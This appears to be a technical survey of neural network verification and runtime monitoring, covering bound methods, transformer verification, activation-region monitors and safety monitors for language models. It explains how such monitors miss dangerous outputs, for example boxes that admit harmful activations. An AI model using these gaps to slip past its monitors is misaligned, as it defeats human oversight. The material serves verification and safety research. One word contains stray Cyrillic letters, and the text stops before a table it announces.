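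For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the general rule is

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. A ReLU like this, whose input can have either sign, is called unstable. When only one sign is possible, the verifier needs no approximation.

CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used verifiers, both use this rule, and Baader and colleagues describe them as mathematically identical. To bound a weighted sum of activations from above, they replace each activation that has a positive weight with its upper line and each activation that has a negative weight with its lower line. No replacement can lower the total, so the result is a valid upper bound. The verifier repeats this layer by layer, working backwards from the output, until it has a linear formula in the inputs alone, whose maximum over a box is easy to compute.

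*Static Analysis of Neural Networks* (Urban, 2020) shows with an example why it helps to substitute all the way back to the inputs. The network's two inputs, a and b, lie between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is that the first output always exceeds the second. A simpler method also keeps formulas, but starts again with a plain range at each unstable ReLU. It puts the first output between 0 and 5 and the second between 0 and 1. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove the property. Substituting back through the ReLU to the inputs shows that the first output is at least 0.5a + 0.5b + 2, and therefore at least 2. The second output never exceeds 1, so the property holds.

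Linear bounds take much more computation than interval arithmetic. The verifier needs the range of a ReLU's input before it can draw the lines for that ReLU, so it has to repeat the backward pass for every layer. For a network with L layers of w activations each, interval arithmetic takes about 2Lw² multiplications, and linear bounds take on the order of L²w³. With ten layers of a thousand activations, that is roughly 20 million multiplications for interval arithmetic and 100 billion for linear bounds.

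The choice of λ affects how tight the bounds are, but any value from 0 to 1 is sound. DeepPoly uses 1 if the positive part of the range is longer than the negative part, and 0 otherwise. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, searches for the values that give the tightest bound. The search would not help on the small network, because both activations have positive weights and so the upper bound never uses the lower lines.

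The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines (λ = 0 and λ = 1) and the upper one, and a linear programming solver computes the bound from all the inequalities. No method that treats each ReLU separately can be tighter. On the small network, the triangle relaxation still gives a bound of 3, because x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 satisfy every inequality.

### Zonotopes

Zonotopes also keep track of shared causes, but they work forwards. Each source of uncertainty gets its own symbol, which can take any value from −1 to 1. A zonotope is a set of the form

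{ c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₖeₖ : every eᵢ in [−1, 1] },

where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ, called generators, record how each symbol moves the activations. In the small network x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so z₁ = e₁ + e₂ and z₂ = e₁ − e₂. Their sum is exactly 2e₁. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has an example in which two terms cancel completely, leaving only the value 0. Intervals would leave a range.

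Weighted sums of zonotopes are exact, because the layer simply multiplies the centre and each generator by W. For an unstable ReLU, the verifier encloses the graph between two parallel lines with slope λ = u/(u − l) and adds a new symbol for the position between them:

ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μe_new, where μ = −λl/2.

This is sound because every point on the ReLU's graph lies between the lines, so some value of e_new reproduces it. In the small network λ and μ are both ½, which gives

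h₁ = ½(e₁ + e₂) + ½ + ½e₃,

h₂ = ½(e₁ − e₂) + ½ + ½e₄,

s = e₁ + 1 + ½e₃ + ½e₄.

The score therefore lies between −1 and 3. Plain intervals gave the same upper bound but a tighter lower bound of 0. A verifier can compute bounds both ways and keep the tighter one at each end. The zonotope verifier DeepZ stores an interval alongside each zonotope. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes a program that automatically proved DeepZ's rule for weighted sums sound.

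Propagating a zonotope takes only one forward pass, but each unstable ReLU adds a generator that every later layer has to process. A deep network can add thousands. Verifiers limit the number by replacing a group of generators with a box that encloses their combined effect, which *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls order reduction. The result is still sound, but the box doesn't preserve information about which activations move together.

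### Branch and bound

To prove that the small network is safe, the verifier can consider the possible signs of z₁ and z₂ separately. Once the sign of a ReLU's input is fixed, the ReLU is linear and needs no approximation. The verifier starts with z₁:

- If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ ≤ 2, so s ≤ 2. This case is safe.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂. Using the upper line for h₂ gives s ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = (3x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 ≤ 3. This is not good enough, so the verifier also splits on z₂:
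  - If z₂ ≤ 0, then s = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
  - If z₂ ≥ 0, then s = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

Every input falls into one of these cases, so s ≤ 2 on the whole domain. The network therefore passes the safety check, and the bound is exact.

The general method is called branch and bound. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, call it the most effective complete method at present. The verifier first bounds the whole problem with a faster method, such as linear bounds. If that bound is too loose, it picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into the cases z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0, and bounds each part again. Branch and bound is sound because the parts together cover the domain, so the highest of their bounds holds everywhere. It is complete for ReLU networks because the network is linear once every sign is fixed, and a linear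 programming solver can then find its exact maximum.

Splitting into cases makes the running time unpredictable. With n unstable ReLUs there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, and computing exact bounds for ReLU networks is coNP-hard, so no algorithm is likely to be fast on every network. Good bounds help by closing cases early, as with z₁ ≤ 0 above. A verifier can also stop at any time and report the highest bound across all cases, open and closed, which is sound but may be loose. If a monitor raises an alarm when it runs out of time, the worst result is therefore a false alarm.

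Multi-neuron relaxations can avoid some splitting by considering several ReLUs jointly. The most precise one for a single layer uses the convex hull of all combinations of inputs and outputs that the layer can produce. On the small network, this gives s ≤ 2 without any splitting, because a linear score has the same maximum over the hull as over the combinations themselves. Mao and colleagues prove that branch and bound with this relaxation never needs more cases than with one that treats ReLUs separately, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. However, each bound takes much longer to compute.

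### Products of uncertain quantities

Language models are built from transformers, which add operations that the small network lacks. The main one is attention, which lets the model combine information from different tokens. For each token, the model computes a query q, and for every token j that it can draw on, a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. It then calculates

score: aⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d,

weight: wⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_K)),

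output: w₁v₁ + … + w_K v_K,

where d is the length of the query and K is the number of tokens. The function that turns scores into weights is called softmax.

The scores multiply queries by keys, and both are uncertain. The layers so far multiplied uncertain activations only by fixed weights. Suppose the small network then computed z₁z₂. Interval arithmetic multiplies the ends of the ranges and gives [−4, 4]. The true range is [−1, 1], because z₁z₂ = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂².

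A linear bound on a product is a plane. If q lies between q_L and q_U and k lies between k_L and k_U, then q − q_L and k_U − k cannot be negative, so neither can their product. Multiplying out and rearranging gives

qk ≤ k_U q + q_L k − q_L k_U.

Starting from (q_U − q)(k − k_L) ≥ 0 gives another sound plane:

qk ≤ k_L q + q_U k − q_U k_L.

Each of the two planes is tight on one side of the curved surface and loose on the other. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, point out that the leading earlier method always used the same plane, which caused unnecessary false alarms. Taking the lower of the two planes at each point would be tighter, but the result is no longer a plane, and the number of pieces to track would multiply at every step. They express the lower of the two planes with a ReLU and apply existing methods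 for bounding ReLUs. The resulting bound is either one of the planes or a weighted average of both. For z₁z₂, the planes are 4x₂ + 4 and −4x₂ + 4, and either alone allows values up to 8. Their average is 4 everywhere, which is no better than interval arithmetic and still far above the true maximum of 1.

Polynomial zonotopes do better because their symbols can be multiplied together. According to *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024), ordinary zonotopes are exact for addition but not for multiplication, while polynomial zonotopes are exact for both. In the small network,

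z₁z₂ = (e₁ + e₂)(e₁ − e₂) = e₁² − e₂².

Each square lies between 0 and 1, so the product lies in [−1, 1], which is the exact range. But multiplying two 100-term expressions can produce 10,000 terms. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep the largest terms and replace the rest with a box. This is sound because any product of symbols lies between −1 and 1. If they kept no terms, the method would reduce to interval arithmetic.

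### Attention weights that sum to 1

A weight is highest when its own score is as high as possible and all the other scores are as low as possible. This gives a range for each weight, but the ranges don't account for the weights always summing to 1.

Zhang and colleagues show what is lost by treating each weight's range separately, using three tokens whose weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Suppose the verifier has to prove that the first token always receives the most weight. Taken separately, the ranges allow the first and second tokens to have 0.5 each, so the proof fails. But the weights must sum to 1, and the lowest values, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, already do. No weight can be higher, so the first token always leads by 0.2.

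Usually the constraint still lets the values vary. If the ranges were [0.45, 0.7], [0.25, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4], the minimums would sum to 0.9, leaving 0.1 to distribute. In the worst case all of it goes to the second token, which then has 0.35 and still trails the first by 0.1. Treating the ranges separately would have allowed the second token to lead by 0.05. With looser ranges the constraint may not help. If enough is left over to raise the second token to its maximum, and the third can take the rest, the worst case is the same as without the constraint.

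For this question, the verifier can skip softmax. The token with the highest score always has the highest weight, so the verifier only needs to bound the differences between scores. The constraint that the weights sum to 1 matters more for the output of attention, which is a weighted average of the values. If all three values in Zhang and colleagues' example are 10, the output is always 10. But the separate ranges allow the weights to sum to as much as 1.6, so the computed output ranges from 10 to 16.

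Even with the constraint, ranges for the weights are not quite the best a verifier can do. Suppose three tokens have values 0, 1 and 2, and exp(aⱼ) lies between 1 and 2 for each. Every weight then lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and the verifier wants the lowest possible output:

- With separate ranges, the bound is 0.2×0 + 0.2×1 + 0.2×2 = 0.6.
- With weights that sum to 1, it is 0.5×0 + 0.3×1 + 0.2×2 = 0.7.
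- Working directly from the scores, the true minimum is (2×0 + 1×1 + 1×2)/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.75.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) prove in *Vertex-Softmax* that the true minimum of the output is always easy to find. If all scores but one are fixed, the output moves in only one direction as the remaining score rises, so the minimum has every score at one end of its range. At the minimum, the tokens with the lowest values also have their highest possible scores, and the rest have their lowest. After sorting the K tokens by value, the verifier therefore only has to try K + 1 cut-off points instead of all 2ᴷ combinations. No sound method that uses only the fixed values and the range of each score can give a tighter bound.

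Rezazadeh and Davoodi added this step to CROWN and tested it on small attention models that classify handwritten digits. For a model that distinguishes 0 from 1, with each pixel allowed to change by 0.03, the share of correctly classified images with a proof rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. The better rule for softmax did not make up for loose score ranges in a model that distinguishes all ten digits, where the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

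To improve on this, a verifier has to record how the scores depend on one another. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) does this by expressing every weight in the same symbols. When the verifier subtracts one weight from another, it takes into account that one tends to fall as the other rises.

### Layer normalisation

Transformers also rescale their activations repeatedly through layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's d activations from each one and divides the result by their standard deviation. This division can make a bound loose, because if the computed range of the standard deviation comes close to zero, the computed range of the result becomes very wide.

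Two facts about the result prevent this. The normalised activations n₁ to n_d sum to 0, and their squares sum to at most d. If one of them is n, the others sum to −n, so their squares sum to at least n²/(d − 1). Adding n² itself gives

n² + n²/(d − 1) ≤ d, and therefore |n| ≤ √(d − 1).

With 128 activations, no normalised activation can be larger than about 11.3, however loose the earlier bounds were. This limit is far above a typical normalised activation, which is about 1, but it stops errors from growing indefinitely.

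Zhang and colleagues measured how much these constraints help on a synthetic two-layer transformer with 1,218 parameters. The table gives the average width of the output range when each input number can change by 0.01 or by 0.1.

| Method | Change of 0.01 | Change of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 63.7 | 76.6 |
| Polynomial zonotopes, no constraints | 1.10 | 4,481 |
| With the layer normalisation limit | 1.10 | 8.3 |
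| With weights that sum to 1 | 0.70 | 656 |
| With both constraints | 0.70 | 7.6 |

For small changes, most of the benefit comes from the weights summing to 1. For large changes, polynomial zonotopes without constraints do much worse than plain intervals, and the layer normalisation limit makes them usable. These figures come from only three inputs. For the later layers of larger models, Zhang and colleagues estimate one error term by sampling and multiply it by a safety factor, so those bounds are not strictly sound.

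### What intervals can prove in principle

The false alarm on the small network came from the way it computes its score, not from the score itself. Suppose one more step were added at the end:

s′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − s).

Since s never exceeds 2, s′ always equals s. But interval arithmetic now gives an exact bound: s is in [0, 4], so 2 − s is in [−2, 2], ReLU(2 − s) is in [0, 2], and s′ is in [0, 2]. This method is not practical, because the designer must already know the maximum of s to choose the 2. Mao and colleagues use a similar trick to show that any ReLU network has an equivalent one that a strong relaxation can bound exactly.

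A more general result holds for intervals. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extend to most common activation functions a theorem that others had proved for ReLUs. Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain, and let δ be any positive tolerance. Then there is a network N such that, for every box B in the domain,

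[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ N#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the true minimum and maximum of f on B, and N#(B) is the range that interval arithmetic computes for N. In other words, some network both approximates f and has nearly exact interval bounds. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves a related result for networks that compute with rounded numbers.

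The theorem assumes that the designer is free to choose the network. It does not guarantee that an ordinarily trained network will have good interval bounds, or that training can produce one that does. The proof divides the domain into a fine grid and builds a part of the network for each piece, so the network's size grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient construction exists.

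The tolerance δ is essential. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2. The network's output must be negative at the outer points, positive at the middle one, and cross zero halfway between neighbouring points, at −1 and 1. An ideal proof would show that the output is positive on every interval around 0 that stops short of −1 and 1. They prove that interval arithmetic cannot do this for any ReLU network. Because the output is zero at both −1 and 1, the computed bounds will include zero for some interval strictly between them.

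This result is less damaging than it sounds, because it applies only when the proofs must extend as far as the halfway points. If intervals of radius 0.9 are enough, the output can stay away from zero on all of them, and Wang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists. But that network may need several layers. Mirman and colleagues show that, for a required radius of α, a network with one hidden layer fails once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 alternating points. For a radius of 0.5, that is nine points.

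### Limits of the tighter methods

Baader and colleagues asked which piecewise linear functions each method can bound exactly if the designer may choose any ReLU network that computes the function. The table combines their results with those of Mao and colleagues and adds the bounds for the small network.

| Method | Bound on s | Functions of one variable it can bound exactly | Can it bound max(x, y) exactly? |
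|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | those that only rise or only fall | no |
| CROWN and DeepPoly | 3 | also those that bend only upwards | no |
| Triangle relaxation | 3 | also those that bend only upwards | no |
| Multi-neuron relaxation | 2 | all | yes |

When Baader and colleagues wrote, it was still an open question whether CROWN, DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation could bound every function of one variable exactly. With two variables, they can't do this even for the maximum of two numbers. The natural way to compute it is max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). For inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. No other way of writing the function as a ReLU network makes the relaxation exact on every box of inputs.

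Multi-neuron relaxations also have limits, as an example from Mao and colleagues shows. The pairs of activations (u₁, u₂) that a layer can produce form a triangle with two thin spikes along the axes. The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for all of these pairs. But their convex hull fills in the space between the spikes, including the point (1, 1), where the result is 0. A layer-by-layer relaxation must include that point even though no input produces it, so it can't prove a lower bound above 0.

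Relaxations that span several layers can avoid this error. But Mao and colleagues prove that for any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, there are networks on which the error of a relaxation spanning that fraction is arbitrarily large. They call this the universal convex barrier and have checked the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. The networks in the proof are constructed to make the relaxation fail, so the theorem doesn't predict how large the error will be on a trained network. It does rule out a verifier that relies on a single convex relaxation and never raises a false alarm on any network. To be complete, a verifier has to divide the problem into cases, as branch and bound does.

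## Checking at run time that the proof still applies

Every bound in the last section depends on an assumption about the inputs. The small network is safe when x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, but if a faulty sensor reports 1.5, the proof no longer applies. A program can check two inputs directly, but a range check is little help with a camera image, because a photograph of a motorway and a screen of random noise both have pixel values in the permitted range. A monitor can check the network's activations instead, but this gives a guarantee only if the designer has proved something about the layers that follow.

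### Pairing a proof with a membership test

Cut the network at one of its layers. Let h(x) be the activations at the cut and let g be the rest of the network, so the output is g(h(x)). The designer chooses a region S of possible activations and makes sure of two things:

offline proof: for every h in S, g(h) is safe;

membership test: for every input x, if h(x) is not in S, then M raises an alarm.

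Together they imply

for every input x: if g(h(x)) is unsafe, then M raises an alarm.

If the output is unsafe, the offline proof implies that h(x) was outside S, so the membership test raises an alarm. This holds even for inputs that nobody expected. The verifier doesn't have to analyse the layers before the cut, so they can be any size.

In the small network, the designer can cut after h₁ and h₂ and choose S = {h₁ ≤ 1.2, h₂ ≤ 1.2}. Every run inside S has s = h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2.4, which is below the threshold of 2.5. Two inputs show what happens outside S:

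- Input (1.5, 0) is outside the expected range. It gives h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 and s = 3, which is dangerous, and the monitor raises an alarm.
- Input (0.8, 0.6) is within the expected range. It gives h₁ = 1.4, h₂ = 0.2 and s = 1.6, which is harmless, but the monitor raises an alarm anyway because h₁ is above 1.2.

A larger S produces fewer false alarms but is harder to prove safe. The table shows this for inputs spread evenly over the original domain, where every alarm is false.

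| Limit on h₁ and h₂ | Highest s in S | Does the proof succeed? | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | yes | 25% |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | yes | 16% |
| 1.25 | 2.5 | yes | 14% |
| 1.3 | 2.6 | no | 12% |

With a limit of 1.3, the monitor would miss the input (1.3, 0), which has a score of 2.6. In a deeper network, enlarging S often makes the proof difficult long before S contains anything dangerous, because a larger region leaves more ReLUs unstable.

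The best region for the small network is h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2.5, which contains every safe activation and so causes no false alarms. But testing whether an activation is in this region means computing s and comparing it with 2.5, so a direct check on the finished output would work equally well.

The pairing is more useful when safety also depends on something the monitor cannot read yet, such as a sensor error or the next message from a user. Let e be this unknown and E the set of values it can take. The offline proof then has to show that

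for every h in S and every e in E: g(h, e) is safe.

The proof also lets the designer know before deployment which part of the system's operation is safe, whereas a check on outputs only catches failures as they happen.

### Working backwards from safe outputs

The preimage of the safe outputs is the set of all activations that lead to a safe output, and any subset of it can serve as S. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) describes how to find such a subset with linear bounds. The verifier starts from a box and computes a linear upper bound on the danger score that holds throughout the box. Wherever in the box this bound is at most 2.5, the score is too, so those points form a region that is proved safe.

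The same method can be applied to the inputs. For the small network, the linear bound in the last section was s ≤ x₁ + 2, which proves that every input with x₁ ≤ 0.5 is safe. These inputs make up three quarters of the original domain, although the whole domain is safe. Splitting the domain into smaller boxes and computing a new bound for each would prove more of it safe.

Computing the exact preimage is #P-hard, as *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula, and probably much harder than finding one. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) use randomised decision trees to propose regions and then refine them by sampling. With high confidence, only a small fraction of the points in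 the resulting region is unsafe. If a designer uses such a region as S, the monitor's guarantee becomes statistical too.

### Regions built from recorded activations

Most published monitors of this kind are built from data instead. Their designers run the training inputs through the network, record the activations at a late layer, and draw a region around them. The monitor raises an alarm when a new activation falls outside that region.

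Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record only whether each ReLU is on (positive) or off (zero). For each class, they store the set of patterns from all correctly classified training images, then add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons. The monitor raises an alarm if a new image's pattern is not in the set for the predicted class.

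They tested this on a network that classifies handwritten digits and gets 1.19% of the test images wrong. Multiplying their figures gives the share of these errors that the monitor caught.

| γ | Images that raised an alarm | Alarms on misclassified images | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

Enlarging the region made the alarms rarer and more often justified, but the monitor then missed about five errors in six. The paper calls the method sound because an alarm always means the pattern is new, but the method does not guarantee that an error will raise an alarm.

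On/off patterns are also a poor basis for an offline proof about the size of an output. In the small network, inputs (1, 0) and (1.5, 0) each switch on both ReLUs, so they have the same pattern, but their scores are 2 and 3. A region made of whole patterns therefore can't include the safe input without also including the dangerous one.

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) record the activation values themselves. They divide each class's activations into clusters and draw the smallest box around each cluster. A test takes less than a millisecond per image, because it only compares each activation with two numbers. They prove that the monitor never raises an alarm on an input used to build it. They also state that an activation inside a box implies nothing about whether the input belongs to the class.

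In the small network, a box around safe data can contain a dangerous input. Suppose the recorded inputs are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their activations are (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and each has a score of 2. The smallest box around these activations is 0 ≤ h₁ ≤ 2, 0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 2. The dangerous input (1.5, 0) produces the activations (1.5, 1.5), which lie inside the box, so the monitor raises no alarm. Drawing a separate box around each point would exclude this input, but the monitor would then raise an alarm on almost every input. A better option is to record the sum of the activations as well as their separate values. The sum was 2 each time, so the designer can add the condition h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which makes the offline proof immediate and causes no false alarms in the original domain.

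Octagons are boxes with extra conditions of this kind for every pair of activations. When Henzinger and colleagues tested them on handwritten digits, monitoring 10,000 images took 121 seconds with octagons and 2 seconds with boxes. Monitoring four layers with boxes also detected more unfamiliar images, with fewer false alarms, than monitoring one layer with octagons. The extra conditions were therefore not worth the time for detecting novelty, though they may be for a proof.

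Later versions mostly try to reduce false alarms. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, uses interval arithmetic to bound the activations that can result when each training input changes by up to a chosen amount Δ. The monitor's region encloses all these bounds, so an input within Δ of a training input never raises an alarm. This guarantee doesn't rule out missed dangerous cases. On a laboratory race track, the method cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%, and the monitor detected darkness, construction sites and ice about as often as before. The larger region makes the offline proof about the later layers harder.

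In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) also draw boxes around the activations of misclassified training images. The monitor accepts an activation that lies only in boxes for correct answers, returns "uncertain" if it also lies in a box for wrong answers, and rejects it otherwise. To measure how coarse the boxes are, they divide the space into a grid and estimate what fraction of the cells the boxes cover. They built 480 monitors for handwritten digits and tested them on digits and pictures of clothing. Most settings produced few false alarms but many misses, and shrinking the boxes reduced the misses. An activation that resembles past errors is a useful warning, but the method cannot recognise a kind of error that the training data did not contain.

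*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no box test with a score that counts how many values fall outside their recorded ranges, across several layers. With a network trained on small photographs, an image from a clearly different collection scored higher than a familiar one about 94% of the time, and an image from a similar collection did so about 91% of the time. The method detects unfamiliar inputs well, but familiar inputs can be dangerous too, and it doesn't guarantee an alarm for them.

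### Adding the proof about later layers

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, DATE 2020) combует a region built from recorded data with a proof about the network layers after it. The paper studies a network that Audi developed to read camera images and suggest where a car should drive next. One property the researchers wanted to prove was that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

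Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a formula about pixels, so the researchers trained a second, small network to recognise right-hand bends from the activations at a late layer. The verifier then searched S for an activation that this classifier labels as a right-hand bend but that makes the later layers suggest steering far left. If there is none, the property holds for every activation in S.

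They first considered choosing S by sound static analysis from all possible pixel values. This always produced counterexamples unlike anything a car would see, such as images without textures. Instead, they recorded activations on a stretch of the German A9 motorway and enclosed them in a region. The monitor raises an alarm when an activation falls outside that region. Simple boxes were often too coarse for the proof, so in some cases they also recorded how much neighbouring activations differed.

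With this method, the researchers could rule out the network steering far left on a right-hand bend, but not going straight. They suspected that the network itself was the reason. For some other conditions, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, the classifier did little better than chance. They think the late layers discard information that the network doesn't need for its output.

The classifier has the same weakness as the labeller discussed earlier. If the classifier fails to recognise a bend, the proof does not cover that image, and the activation may still lie inside S. The researchers therefore call the guarantee statistical whenever the classifier is imperfect. The paper doesn't report how often the monitor raises an alarm, so we can't tell how many false alarms a driver would have faced.

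Prophecy (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), a tool from NASA Ames and Carnegie Mellon University, automates much of this process. A decision tree learns rules such as "if these activations are below these limits, the network answers 5". A verifier then tries to prove each rule, and a monitor can test new inputs against the rules. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the verifier proved one rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. That rule concerns the last layer, which has one neuron for each digit, so there was little left to analyse. The rule covered 78% of the fives in the test set, so a monitor that relied on it alone would raise an alarm on more than a fifth of them. For a rule about the digit 2, one layer earlier, the verifier had ruled out only six of the nine wrong answers after 20 minutes.

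The monitor also has to test for exactly the region that the verifier covered. In Prophecy, the verifier works on the smallest boxes around the images that satisfy the rule, one for the pixels and one for the activations. Inputs outside these boxes can also satisfy the rule, so a monitor that tests only the rule can accept inputs that the proof doesn't cover.

Gopinath and colleagues also extracted rules from CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions, but did not prove them. One rule predicted that CLIP would classify an image correctly. It held for every training image it covered, but for only 67% of the test images.

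### A small verified module after a large model

Designers can also keep the part after the cut small. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides a robot's software into a large controller and a small safety module. The controller reads camera images and instructions and sends the module a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The module uses these numbers and sensor readings, such as distances to obstacles, to choose the action. The module has two layers of 32 units each, which is small enough for verifiers to handle. The safety property must hold whatever numbers the controller sends, so an error by the controller cannot invalidate it.

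A verifier divides the module's possible inputs into a certified region and the rest. If an input is in the certified region, the robot carries out the chosen action. Otherwise, a program called a shield checks the action and replaces it if it is unsafe. In simulation, the shielded robots never violated the safety rules.

| Task | Certified share of inputs | Actions replaced | Success without shield | Success with shield |
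|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, off-the-shelf controller | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

A larger certified region did not always mean fewer interventions, because a robot can spend much of its time in a small uncertified part.

The researchers also tested a real robot indoors. It had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, while 27.8% of runs without the shield ended in a collision. Eighteen runs are too few to rule out a true collision rate as high as about 15% with the shield. The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of runs both with and without the shield, which was active in 7.8% of steps.

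For the simulated robots, the certificate guarantees with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region's volume is unsafe, so it is not a full proof. A robot could violate the rules more often than that if it tends to visit the unsafe part. A strictly sound version would need a verifier that allows no unsafe part, and it would probably certify a smaller region.

A monitor can also update the region it checks as the system runs. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that over-approximates the set of states the system can soon reach from its present state. It then verifies that a neural certificate, a trained function meant to show that the system is safe, is valid on that set. The set is much smaller than the whole domain, but the verifier has to finish before the system moves on.

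### Language models

A language model's output depends, through attention, on the activations of earlier tokens as well as the newest one, so S has to cover them all. With 1,000 tokens and 4,000 activations each, that is four million numbers to check.

The membership test is still manageable because, in most language models, the activations of earlier tokens do not change when a new one arrives. The monitor can therefore test each token's activations once against a region S₁. If every token passes, the full list of activations lies in S₁ × S₁ × … × S₁, with one copy of S₁ for each token.

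The offline proof is much harder, because it has to cover every combination of activations from S₁, including many that no text produces. The output of attention is a weighted average of the tokens' values, so it stays in any box that contains all those values, and a verifier can use this to cover texts of any length at once. But the bound allows any attention weights, so it is likely to be very loose after several layers.

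Cutting after the last attention layer avoids the problem, because only the newest token's activations affect what follows. *CSV-Decode* (2025) shows that sound bounds are practical at this point. The method divides the vocabulary into groups and uses the final activations to compute an upper bound on the token scores in each group. It can then skip groups that cannot contain the highest-scoring tokens. A designer could use similar bounds to prove that no activation in S leads to a forbidden token, but the proof would add little because a program can read the token before showing it to the user.

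The greater difficulty is that each token the model produces becomes part of its next input. A dangerous answer can consist entirely of harmless tokens, so a proof about the next token is not enough. One way to cover whole answers is to prove that the model never leaves S:

for every state h in S and every token t the model may choose: next(h, t) is in S.

Here h contains the activations of all tokens so far, and next(h, t) is the state after the model has processed t. If this holds and no complete answer reached within S is dangerous, a single test at the start is enough. But the new token passes through every layer, so the verifier must also analyse the layers before the cut, which removes the main advantage of the design. The bounds may also widen with each token, since attention can amplify small changes, as *Chaos in reason* (2026) notes.

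Without such a proof, the monitor can test every new token and raise an alarm when the model leaves S. The guarantee then covers only what the designer has proved about the next step, and part of a dangerous answer may reach the user before the alarm.

Researchers have built monitors with regions of this kind for language models, but they learn the regions from examples. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a safe region with flat faces in activation space and a method that steers the model back when it leaves. *BarrierSteer* (2026) defines the region with trained safety classifiers and steers the model with a method from control theory. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025), the monitor computes a value for each new state and raises an alarm if the value is zero or below, which is supposed to mean that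 a harmful completion is inevitable. All three can test whether an activation is inside the region, and they may prevent many harmful answers. But none has an offline proof that every answer produced inside the region is harmless, so passing the test doesn't guarantee harmless text.

Sound bounds on whole answers exist for individual prompts. *BEAVER* (2025) explores the tree of possible responses and adds up their probabilities. Suppose responses with a total probability of 90% meet the specification, 2% violate it, and 8% are unexplored. The probability of a violation is then between 2% and 10%, and further exploration can only narrow the range. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) obtains bounds in a similar way. Neither method needs a region of activations, but each result applies to only one prompt, so the computation has to start again for the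 next.

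## Measuring false alarms and their cost

Suppose people run a model 10 million times a day, and one run in 100,000 is dangerous. A sound check with a false-alarm rate of 1% catches all 100 dangerous runs. It also flags about 100,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

### Base rates

Let π be the base rate, the share of all runs that are dangerous, and let β be the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless runs that raise an alarm. For a sound check, the share of alarms that are real is

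π / (π + (1 − π)β).

When danger is much rarer than false alarms, the probability that an alarm is real is close to π/β. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth therefore makes an alarm about ten times as likely to be real. The table shows the result for 10 million runs a day.

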